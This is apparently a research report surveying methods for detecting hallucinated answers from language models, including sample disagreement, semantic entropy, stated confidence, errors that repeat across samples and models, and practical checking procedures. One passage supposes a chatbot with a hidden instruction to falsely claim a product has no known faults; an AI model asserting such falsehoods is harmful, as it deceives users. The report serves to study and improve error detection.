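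*PARALLAX* (2026) proposes also comparing any detector with an AUROC above 0.85 to a baseline that uses only the surface text of the answers. If the detector's AUROC is less than 0.05 higher than the baseline's, the result may reflect the benchmark's wording rather than a sign of hallucination inside the model.

### Larger and newer models

There is less evidence from larger models, and none of it compares stated confidence with disagreement on a frontier model from 2026. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) tested stated confidence in 33 models. The median model stated at least 90% on 91% of the questions, so answers still cluster near the top of the scale, as they do in small models. But differences within that range can still be informative. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77 in three models that reason before answering (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Thinking), higher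 than in any of the four OpenHalDet models on question answering.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for GPT-4.1, semantic entropy beat P(True) on SimpleQA, while P(True) did better on three other question sets. We would expect this if the model's wrong answers vary more between samples on SimpleQA's rare facts than on more familiar material. The paper's main result, which doesn't depend on that explanation, is that classifiers trained on labelled answers did better than either method.

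Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4, the most recent model in these comparisons, along with GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Their seven datasets include general questions, financial and legal knowledge, and amounts on handwritten cheques. They drew 10 samples per prompt, or 20 for the cheques, at a temperature of 1.

Semantic entropy did poorly on GPT-5.4, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62. The table shows the average over the seven datasets for several methods:

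| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Groups of similar answers | 0.55 |
| Von Neumann entropy | Degrees of similarity, without groups | 0.65 |
| CoCoA, better version | Token probabilities and similarity | 0.68 |
| Stacked classifier, best version | Many features of both kinds, plus labelled examples | 0.68 |
| TopK | Variation in token probability between samples | 0.69 |

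Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong, so the entropy was 0. Some of those samples may really have given the same false answer, but the grouping method probably hid differences between others. The researchers grouped answers whose text encodings were similar enough, and Hoche and colleagues found that such encodings can change very little when one key fact changes.

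The results for Von Neumann entropy support this explanation. It uses the same samples and similarities as semantic entropy but doesn't sort the answers into groups. On summaries of invented financial texts, it scored 0.750, compared with 0.492 for semantic entropy. On the cheques, where changing one digit makes an answer wrong, it scored 0.774, compared with 0.500. So GPT-5.4's samples did differ in ways that helped identify errors, and the grouping discarded much of that information.

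TopK normally measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the most likely next tokens. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's interface returned only one token at each step, so TopK measured only how much the average token probability varied between samples. This version still depends on repeated sampling, but it compares probabilities rather than meanings.

These datasets are small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and two of them are the researchers' own. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method. Several datasets also include a text for the model to read, so many of the errors don't come from missing knowledge.

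### Combining the signals

Semantic entropy and token probabilities can fail on different answers, which makes a combination attractive. CoCoA, one of the methods that Pawar and colleagues tested, multiplies two numbers:

score = uncertainty from token probabilities × (1 − average similarity to the samples)

If the uncertainty is 0.5 and the samples are on average 0.9 similar to the answer, the score is 0.05. If they are only 0.6 similar, it is 0.2. The method needs labelled examples only to choose a threshold for warnings. Its weakness is that the two parts are multiplied, so a zero in either makes the score 0. An answer that matches every sample therefore scores 0, even if its tokens were improbable.

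A classifier can learn a more flexible rule. Pawar and colleagues tried a "gated" version, which uses an entropy score when the samples form several groups and a classifier based on token probabilities when they form only one. Their "stacked" version uses a single classifier with both kinds of features for every question.

The stacked classifier came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, compared with seven for CoCoA and five for TopK. In 20 of the 26, its best version was within 0.05 of the best score. The classifier is therefore a good default for someone who has labelled answers of the right kind, but the researchers didn't test whether it works on new kinds of question without retraining.

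These newer studies combine only disagreement, token probabilities and some information about length, without hedges or a stated percentage. The closest test of disagreement combined with a model's own judgment is still the invented-references study, in which the combination did best for every model.

### The four signals side by side

The ranges in the table below are only a rough guide to each signal's strength, because they come from different models, questions and labels. The disagreement range covers semantic entropy in OpenHalDet's question-answering tests, *The Illusion of Progress* and the tests on GPT-5.4. The stated-confidence range comes from OpenHalDet and *Screen Before You Interpret*, and the length range comes from *The Illusion of Progress*. The hedging range comes from Tao and colleagues' results with plain prompts, and it includes the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found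 in small open models.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Typical AUROC | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | Text of several replies | Usually five to ten extra replies, plus the comparisons | 0.59 to 0.77 in small open models; 0.48 to 0.62 on GPT-5.4 | Bad grouping can hide disagreement or create it |
| Stated confidence | Text of one reply | A few extra words or one short follow-up | 0.62 to 0.68 in small open models; 0.75 to 0.77 in three reasoning models | Most answers get 90% or more, and the wording of the request changes the number |
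| Length | Text of one reply | Almost none | 0.67 to 0.69 | Refusals, the type of task and word-overlap labels |
| Hedging | Text of one reply | Almost none | 0.47 to 0.76 | Most answers have no hedge, and some studies count refusals as doubt |

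## When do repeated samples agree on a false answer?

Comparing samples can expose an error only if the wrong answer varies between them. If a model assigns high probability to one false answer, its samples will usually agree as closely as they do on a fact it has learned well. These errors have several causes, and the cause affects which other checks might catch them.

### Why a model settles on one wrong answer

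One cause is a misconception in the training data, which a model learns in the same way as a fact. *Rethinking Hallucinations* tested older open models on multiple-choice questions while changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Most of the wrong choices stayed the same on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, but many changed on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers reordered the worked examples for TruthfulQA but the answer options for Med-HALT, and reordering the options could disturb a model more.

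A model can also repeat one guess without having learned anything false, which is probably what happened with Masahito Noto's "baseball". In another example, Darshan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for the language of the people whose principal town was Anhaica. All three samples answered Timucua. The correct answer is Apalachee, which also comes from northern Florida. It is still unclear what makes one guess dominate. When the researchers tested whether the popularity of a question's subject could explain which errors were stable, the AUROC was 0.41, which is below chance.

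Further training can make a model put more of its probability on one answer, including a wrong one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again with a distracting introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. With that request, about 20% of the errors from Mistral-7B began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5, so two samples would both start with that token at least 25% of the time. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of the errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9, so two samples would both start with it at least 81% of the time. The researchers report similar results for Llama and Gemma models.

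The same experiment suggests that the prompt itself is a cause, since the models could answer the plain question. For the two Mistral models, 10% to 40% of errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether the researchers measured certainty by token probability or by semantic entropy. Repeated samples start from the same prompt, so comparing them can't reveal an error that the prompt causes.

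These confident errors also recurred on the same questions. With confidence measured by token probability, Llama-3.1-8B made confident errors under both introductions on 27% of the TriviaQA questions where it made one under at least one introduction. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by about 4%.

Samples could also agree on a deliberate falsehood. If a chatbot has a hidden instruction to claim that a product has no known faults, every new conversation includes that instruction, so the samples will probably agree. Details the model has to improvise, such as the date of a safety test that never took place, might still vary. This is an inference from how sampling works, since none of these experiments tested deliberate falsehoods.

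### How common are stable errors?

Darshan and colleagues provide the most direct estimate. They tested two models that write token by token, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two that fill in a whole text over repeated passes, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Each model answered 200 to 1,050 questions from each of three datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA), with three samples per question. When all three samples were wrong, the researchers counted the error as stable if at least two gave the same answer.

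The result depends heavily on what counts as the same answer:

| Model | Stable share of errors, matching by words | Stable share of errors, matching by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream-7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |

The main analysis treated two answers as the same if they shared at least half of their distinct words. This can group answers that differ in the key fact, such as "The composer of The Dam Busters March was John Moore" and the same sentence naming Edward Elgar. The second analysis required each answer to entail the other, so it separates answers that agree on the key fact when one includes an extra detail. The true share for Qwen and Llama is probably between the two columns. Even at the lower figures, comparing samples would miss many of these models' errors.

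A few of the stable errors are repeated refusals to answer rather than false claims. When asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and it couldn't determine the answer. This counted as a stable error because no sample contained the reference answer, "Greek Orthodox". Repeated refusals were rare for LLaDA and Dream, at no more than 2.2% of the questions that both models got wrong, but there is no such count for Llama or Qwen.

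### Is the detectability gap circular?

Darshan and colleagues then measured how well disagreement separated each kind of error from right answers. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.55 for stable errors and from 0.80 to 0.96 for unstable ones. They call this difference the detectability gap.

Much of this gap follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. With three samples, essentially either all the answers match, two match, or none do. The researchers used these patterns both to sort the errors and to compute the disagreement score. An unstable error, where no two answers match, therefore gets the highest possible score, and a right answer can at most tie with it. If 10% of the questions answered correctly also produced three different answers, the AUROC for unstable errors would be 0.95 for any model or set of questions. Stable errors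 look like right answers because the researchers selected them for agreement. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and treat the raw gap as a description, not as evidence.

The split is still useful for understanding a detector's overall score, which is a weighted average of its scores on the two groups. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77.4% of the errors were stable:

0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61

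If only 30% of LLaDA's errors had been stable, as with Dream, the same two scores would have given an overall AUROC of 0.82. A detector can therefore look much better on one model than another just because the second repeats more of its mistakes.

To find out how much of the gap was real, the researchers kept the two groups but scored them in other ways. They first measured how much the wording of the full replies varied and how far apart the replies' text encodings were. The gap shrank to 0.13–0.29 for wording and 0.08–0.26 for encodings, but it remained in all 12 combinations. The new scoring reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because the scores still came from the same three samples that determined the groups.

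In a stricter test, the researchers drew 18 answers from LLaDA to each of 50 questions per dataset, used nine to sort the errors and scored the other nine. On TriviaQA the gap was about 0.3 for both wording and encodings. On HotpotQA it was 0.14 for wording and 0.08 for encodings. On PopQA, the source of the baseball example, it was only 0.07 and 0.02, so the result did not clearly hold there.

The last test used a classifier that flags errors without comparing samples. LLaDA and Dream settle on some tokens earlier than others as they fill in a text, and the classifier used the timing and the confidence at that point. It also did worse on stable errors than on unstable ones. The gap was 0.09 to 0.12 for LLaDA, while for Dream it was statistically significant only on PopQA. The classifier could still detect stable errors to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

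By definition, disagreement between samples misses repeated errors. The study adds an estimate of how many errors repeat and some evidence that these errors are also harder to detect from a single reply. The second finding is less certain because it comes only from models that fill in a whole text.

### Errors that no rewording corrects

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Kim and colleagues, divides errors differently, by whether any version of the question produced the right answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with up to 30 paraphrases of each, several instructions and five sampling settings. An error was recoverable if any combination of paraphrase, instruction and setting gave the right answer. It was persistent if every combination gave a wrong answer with no expression of doubt. If the right answer never appeared but the model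 expressed doubt at least once, the error went in a third group, which we call admitted doubt.

An error can be persistent without being stable. The wrong answers about Kalai's birthday varied between samples, but the error may persist across different wordings of the question. A model can also repeat a wrong answer to one wording but get another wording right.

When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% were admitted doubt. For the median question with a recoverable error, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. A majority vote over the paraphrases would therefore usually choose a wrong answer or reach no decision.

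Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table shows results for the seven that detect them by estimating uncertainty. For the second and fourth rows, the researchers re-sorted the errors after adding an instruction that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". The detectors always received only the original question.

| Average over seven detectors | Persistent | Recoverable | Admitted doubt |
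|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Suspicion score, "I don't know" allowed when sorting | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Share missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Share missed, "I don't know" allowed when sorting | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Detectors scored highest on admitted doubt under both ways of sorting. A detector can therefore do well on a benchmark partly by flagging questions on which the model would have expressed doubt if asked differently. Persistent errors were not especially hard to detect at first, but became harder once the group was limited to errors that the model made even when it could reply "I don't know". But that group was just 4% of all errors, and results differed widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points around the 50%.

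Detectors that used the model's stated uncertainty did best on answers in which the model admitted doubt and worst on persistent errors, which contain no such statements. Detectors that used the model's internal state caught persistent errors more often than detectors that used any other kind of uncertainty signal, and more often than they caught recoverable errors.

These rankings come from very few methods. Two used verbal signals and four used internal ones, with one counted in both groups. The detection figures also give only the share of errors caught, not the rate of false alarms. A detector that flagged every answer would catch every error, so the figures can't show which signal best separates right answers from wrong ones.

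### Do detectors measure correctness at all?

*Rethinking Hallucinations* claims that detectors measure consistency instead of correctness, based on tests of four detectors on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Two of the detectors use token probabilities, one uses text similarity and one adapts the idea behind SelfCheckGPT. The researchers calculated each of 16 models' average scores for right and wrong answers, and checked whether the two averages differed reliably across models. They then repeated the comparison for answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed and answers that did not.

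The averages differed significantly in 11 of the 12 tests of consistency, but in only 6 of the 12 tests of correctness. "More consistency than correctness" is therefore a fairer summary than "consistency, not correctness". On TruthfulQA, none of the four tests of correctness showed a significant difference, which we would expect if most errors there are misconceptions that the models repeat.

The researchers acknowledge that averaging the scores discards much of the information in them, so a detector may be more useful than its result suggests. They also acknowledge that the study covered only basic detectors and multiple-choice questions.

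Equally accurate models can differ widely in consistency. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, but changing the order of the options changed Llama2's choice on 61% of the questions and Llama3's on 31%. One question was about an antibiotic for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, whatever the order of the options. The base version of the same model made the same mistake with the original order but chose other drugs when the order changed.

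### Asking the question in other words

If the wording of a question causes an error, rewording it may help. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) developed a method for this and tested it mainly on GPT-3.5. When asked whether 3,691 is prime, the model repeatedly answered no and listed false factors, but it correctly answered yes when asked whether 3,691 can only be divided by 1 and itself.

The method has a model write ten versions of the question and discards any that change the meaning. The original model answers each version once, and the score is the share of the new answers that don't match the original one. The comparison includes the questions, because "no" to one version can mean the same as "yes" to another. The table compares this with ordinary self-checking, which uses ten samples of the original question:

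| AUROC | Prime numbers | US senators | HotpotQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples of the same question | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Ten reworded questions | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect scores in the first two columns are weaker evidence for the method than they appear, because every question within each set has the same right answer. In the first set, every number was prime, so the right answer was always "yes", and the researchers wrote the false "no" answers themselves. If rewording made GPT-3.5 more likely to agree that any number is prime, the method would score just as well, and the set contains no composite numbers that would reveal this bias. For the senator questions, the right answer was always "no".

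Rewording improved the AUROC by about 0.07 on the other two datasets, which contain open questions with answers that GPT-3.5 wrote and people checked. This result is a better guide to how much rewording can help detect fabricated answers, though GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

Rewording the question can also raise false alarms, because right answers change too. *Rethinking Hallucinations* reports that models typically got 25% to 30% of the questions right on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but only 15% to 20% consistently right. Some of the right answers that changed were probably lucky guesses, which are reasonable to flag even though they are counted as false alarms when answers are labeled only right or wrong.

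The results from Kim and colleagues suggest how often rewording might reveal a recoverable error. If each rewording has a 17% chance of producing the right answer, ten rewordings will include at least one right answer about 84% of the time, or about 75% of the time if the chance is 13%. These figures assume that the rewordings succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic. A single right answer would be hard to pick out, but it would create disagreement and prompt the reader to check.

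### Asking a different model

A second model may not give the false answer that the first model repeats. *SAC3* tested this by having smaller open models answer the same questions. Replacing GPT-3.5's answers to the reworded questions with answers from Guanaco-33B raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.880 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 0.772 to 0.727 on NQ-Open.

Rewording alone caught 97% of a set of false claims about senators, while checks with a second model caught 46% using Guanaco-33B and 21% using Falcon-7B. The researchers explain that both second models refused to answer many of the questions. A second model is useful only if it can answer the question, which is least likely for obscure facts.

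Darshan and colleagues also gave the same 600 open questions to LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA made stable errors on 275 of them. On those 275, Dream gave a right answer in at least one of its three samples for only 27, made an unstable error on 181 and made a stable error on 67. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Dream rarely supplied the right answer, but its samples disagreed on about two thirds of these questions, which would have been a reason for doubt. Dream's answers vary much more than those of the other three models, so this check might work less well with another pair of models.

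Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

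More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. In the smaller group of models, their regression predicts about 74% agreement for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, because two models that both chose the truly correct option would then appear to make the same mistake. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others.

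Models with different brand names may still be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found no public statement of any connection between the two. They also found that a model judging others without a reference answer tends to overrate weaker models, because it accepts errors it would make itself. Both the detectors and the judges that label answers could therefore miss stable errors that several models share.

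How often two models make the same mistake varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among pairs of answers in which at least one was wrong, the share in which both models made the same mistake ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs of models. A model from a pair at the low end of that range would be a much better second opinion on the other's answers, although the share also depends on how accurate each model is.

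For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote often failed to select it. This figure probably overstates what the models had learned, because at least one of 15 models choosing from a short list of options will often be right by luck.

Shared errors also occur outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These figures are only indirect evidence about fabricated answers. Unlike recalling a fact, forecasting can go wrong for everyone at once when something unexpected happens.

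### Looking inside the model

An internal probe can flag an answer even when the samples agree, if the model's internal state differs between a learned fact and a default guess. This may explain why internal signals did better on persistent errors.

The evidence on stable errors comes mainly from LLaDA. Darshan and colleagues built a detector that combined the model's internal confidence with comparisons between samples and features of the question. With a false-alarm rate of at most 30%, it caught 58% to 84% of stable errors, depending on the dataset, and 85% to 94% of unstable ones. A false-alarm rate near 30% would be too high for many uses, and the test doesn't show how much the internal signals contributed.

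A misconception could be harder for a probe to detect than a default guess. If a model has learned a myth from thousands of web pages, its internal state may look much the same as it does for a true fact learned the same way. None of these studies separates misconceptions from default guesses, so they can't show whether probes detect both.

### Checking an outside source

An outside source can contradict an answer that a model always repeats. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while other methods corrected few or none. Methods based on uncertainty had an average correction rate of 3.9% for persistent errors, compared with 29.5% for recoverable ones. The researchers suggest that most persistent errors remained even with outside knowledge because the added material often lacked the fact the model needed.

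*Rethinking Hallucinations* tested a system that searched Wikipedia for a relevant passage and added it to the prompt. More answers became consistently right, as we would expect, since both test datasets came from Wikipedia. But many errors that had been the same for every wording of a question now changed with the wording. The researchers traced this to the search, which often found different passages for different wordings.

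When a model answers from search results, rewording the question may change the error it makes. This may be a drawback, but it might help with detection, because comparing samples can catch an error that changes. An observer would have to repeat the search with a reworded question for each sample, because samples that all used the same misleading passage could agree on the same false answer. The source also has to be reliable, because a web search for a common myth may return the pages from which the model learned it.

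## How many samples are enough, and what may one conclude from them?

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.8. Three samples will all repeat it 51% of the time (0.8³), so someone who asks three times has only about an even chance of seeing a different answer. Ten samples will all repeat it 11% of the time. The table shows how often every sample gives the same particular answer, depending on that answer's probability:

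| Samples | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.8 | Probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | Almost never | 1% | 36% |

A few samples are usually enough to expose a guess when the model has many alternatives, but exposing a guess it strongly favours takes more. Extra samples take more computing time and also raise more false alarms. If any mismatch among ten samples counts as a warning, 40% of the answers that the model gives with a probability of 0.95 will trigger one, and many of those are facts it has learned well.

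A softer rule would accept any answer that appears in at least eight of ten samples. An answer with a probability of 0.95 would pass 99% of the time and one with a probability of 0.5 only 5% of the time, but the wrong answer with a probability of 0.8 would pass 68% of the time. More samples would separate 0.8 from 0.95 more reliably. However, a model also gives some true answers with a probability of 0.8, and no number of samples can separate those from wrong answers that are equally probable.

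### What larger samples add

Small samples tend to miss rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared semantic entropy from small samples with an estimate from 100 samples and found that counting the groups gave too low a figure on average. One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

estimated number of meanings = k × n / (n − f)

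Here n is the number of samples, k is the number of different meanings among them, and f is the number of meanings that appeared only once. If ten samples fall into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the estimated number of meanings is 5 × 10 / 7, or about 7, so there are probably about two more that didn't come up. The formula fails when all the samples differ in meaning, because it divides by zero, so the paper combines it with another estimate. The combined version brought the entropy closer to the 100-sample figure for all five models on all four sets of questions.

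Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, measured how much sample size matters for detecting wrong answers. They tested three open models on four sets of questions and compared the usual way of computing semantic entropy from counts with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief and updates it after each sample. The table averages the AUROC over the 12 combinations:

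| Method | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from counts | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy | 0.749 | 0.781 |

With two samples, the Bayesian estimate did nearly as well as simple counting with five. It gets more information from each sample by also using token probabilities. If a sampled answer has a probability of 0.6, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.6, even if the answer has appeared only once. The method can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones. On average, it needed 41% fewer samples than the original method by Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same detection performance.

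The method needs token probabilities, so the saving isn't available to everyone. It also needs a separate set of questions, without reference answers, to learn how many different meanings the answers to a question typically have. Ciosek and colleagues used 200 questions for each combination.

A simpler stopping rule needs only the text of the answers. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes one that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023 for choosing the most common answer to a reasoning problem. After each sample, the program uses the votes for the two most common answers to compute the probability that the leader would keep its majority if sampling continued indefinitely. That probability is about 94% at three votes to none and 97% at four to none. With a 95% threshold, the program would stop after four matching answers, but with one dissenting answer it would need six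 votes to one.

Near ties take many more samples to settle. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work in which the number of samples needed depends on the square of the gap between the top two answers, so halving the gap would require about four times as many. But someone looking for fabrications rarely needs to settle a near tie, because two clearly contradictory answers are already a good reason to check.

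### Can one reply replace ten?

A model's uncertainty about a short answer often shows in its choice of the first word. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used this to estimate uncertainty from a single reply. They took the 100 most likely tokens at the position where the answer begins, computed the entropy H of their probabilities, and converted it to a score from 0 to 1:

first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

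If one token has nearly all the probability, the score is close to 1. It is about 0.85 if two tokens are equally likely and about 0.35 if 20 are. Gabriel and Wang tested the score on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Signal | Replies needed | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning with ten samples | 11 | 0.793 |
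| Agreement in exact wording with ten samples | 11 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence was significantly better than agreement in meaning in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe it as matching agreement rather than beating it. Adding agreement to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. For short factual answers, the ten extra samples therefore mostly repeated information already in the first token's probabilities.

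The method needs token probabilities, and Gabriel and Wang tested it only on short answers from fairly small models. The first token can also hide uncertainty about the rest of the answer. If a model's tokenizer splits years in two, the model could give "19" a high probability but spread its probability for the next token across many options. Like repeated sampling, the score misses false answers to which the model gives a high probability.

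In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sought to avoid the extra computation of sampling, which they put at 5 to 10 times that of a single reply. They drew ten samples for each training question, labelled its semantic entropy as high or low, and trained a simple classifier to predict that label from the model's internal state during a single reply. The training required no reference answers. The classifier could also make a useful prediction from the internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

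These probes detected wrong answers almost as well as full semantic entropy. On types of questions absent from their training data, they beat probes trained on right-or-wrong labels by an average of 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and the length of the answers. On familiar types, the two kinds of probe performed about equally well. Kossen and colleagues trained their probes to predict disagreement, so there is little reason to expect the probes to catch errors that every sample repeats. Like other probes, they require access to the model's internal state.

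### From agreement to a chance of error

The meaning of agreement depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to some kind of question are wrong, and that five samples all agree for 90% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer is wrong when all the samples agree:

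P(wrong given agreement) = (0.30 × 0.25) / (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.11

Counting answers gives the same result. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The samples all agree for 630 of the right answers and 75 of the wrong ones, so 75 of those 705 answers, or about 11%, are wrong. The samples disagree for the other 70 right answers and 225 wrong ones, so 225 of those 295, or about 76%, are wrong.

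The next table keeps the same rates of agreement and changes only the share of answers that are wrong:

| Wrong answers overall | Chance of error if all five agree | Chance of error if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 28% |
| 10% | 3% | 45% |
| 30% | 11% | 76% |
| 50% | 22% | 88% |
| 80% | 53% | 97% |

Errors are rare on questions about capital cities, so most disagreements there would be false alarms. On a question about an obscure athlete, an answer could be more likely wrong than right even after five matching samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all samples agreed, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. With the rates in this example, that would happen if about 78% of all answers were wrong.

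The example also uses rates that are favorable to the method. They give an AUROC of 0.825, which is higher than most of the results for newer models in this report. If the samples agreed for half of the wrong answers instead of a quarter, agreement would lower the chance of error only from 30% to 19%. This could realistically happen, since repeated answers made up as much as 56% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors in the tests by Darshan and colleagues, although those tests required only two of three samples to match.

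### When disagreement is a false alarm

Samples can differ because the question has more than one meaning. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name the sport. Researchers use "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from the question and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, discuss a less obvious case from AmbigQA: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. AmbigQA's creators found that more than half of natural queries were ambiguous. About 16% of TriviaQA questions are also ambiguous, although researchers usually treat that set as unambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that semantic entropy tracked errors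 well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones.

One can't tell from the amount of disagreement which kind of uncertainty caused it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of different meanings among the samples identified questions with several valid answers with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the dataset. It is better to examine the question directly, as *From Answers to Interpretations* also recommends. If the question has two plausible readings, adding the sport, place or date may remove the disagreement.

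A clear question can also have several correct answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues include "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", for which both "yes" and "no" count as correct because the historical evidence conflicts. Here, comparing the reasons in each reply is more useful than comparing the yes-or-no answers.

Answers can also differ only in precision, like the two versions of BSkyB's launch date. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". If both answers could be true, the samples don't contradict each other, but the more precise one may still include an invented detail. If four replies give only the year and a fifth gives the exact day, all five agree on the year, but the first four don't support the day.

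### Checking an answer from a chat window

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide to its Claude models, advises users to run the same prompt several times and compare the outputs, because inconsistencies could indicate hallucinations. Anthropic calls this "Best-of-N verification" but doesn't specify how many runs to make or what to conclude when they all match.

The evidence above suggests the following procedure for someone who can see only the text of the replies:

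1. **Write a specific question.** It should have one reading and call for a name, date or number, not a yes or no.
2. **Ask it in three to five new conversations.** Use exactly the same words each time and switch off any memory of earlier chats.
3. **Compare the specific claims.** Ignore differences in wording, order and tone. For a long reply, choose the claims that matter and ask about each one separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies.
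4. **Reword the question and ask once more.** This can expose an error that depends on the original wording.
5. **Check an outside source if the answer matters.** Do this even if every reply agrees.

If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, five separate conversations will produce at least one different answer about two thirds of the time, and three will do so about half the time. When two replies contradict each other on the main point, the user can stop and look up the answer. A majority vote is risky because the most common answer may just be a guess that the model often repeats.

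*Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023) gives some support for the rewording step. It combined the consistency of answers to reworded questions with a measure of how unusual the question was. On most datasets, removing the consistency signal hurt performance more than removing the unusualness signal. Rewording can accidentally change the question, so the user should check that both versions mean the same thing.

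An outside source means a page or book that the user opens, because a reference from the model is another claim to check. If the replies are identical word for word, the service may be running at a temperature close to 0, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct.

### Checking a model at scale

An evaluation team has more control than a chat user, so it should fix the model version, the prompt and the temperature, and change only the random seed. Five to ten samples per question are common in the research, but ten samples for each of 10,000 questions come to 100,000 replies, and comparing every pair in both directions takes another 90 checks per question. A team with access to token probabilities can start with first-token confidence, which Gabriel and Wang recommend as a baseline for any method that uses repeated sampling.

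For longer replies, Cherif used a simple procedure that a team could copy. A program draws five replies at a temperature of 0.7 and splits each into claims. For each of the ten pairs, it divides the number of claims the two replies share by the number of distinct claims they contain together. Two replies that contain four claims each and share three would get 3/5, or 0.6. The disagreement score is 1 minus the average over all pairs. This score also rises when accurate replies mention different facts, so it works best when the prompt specifies what to cover.

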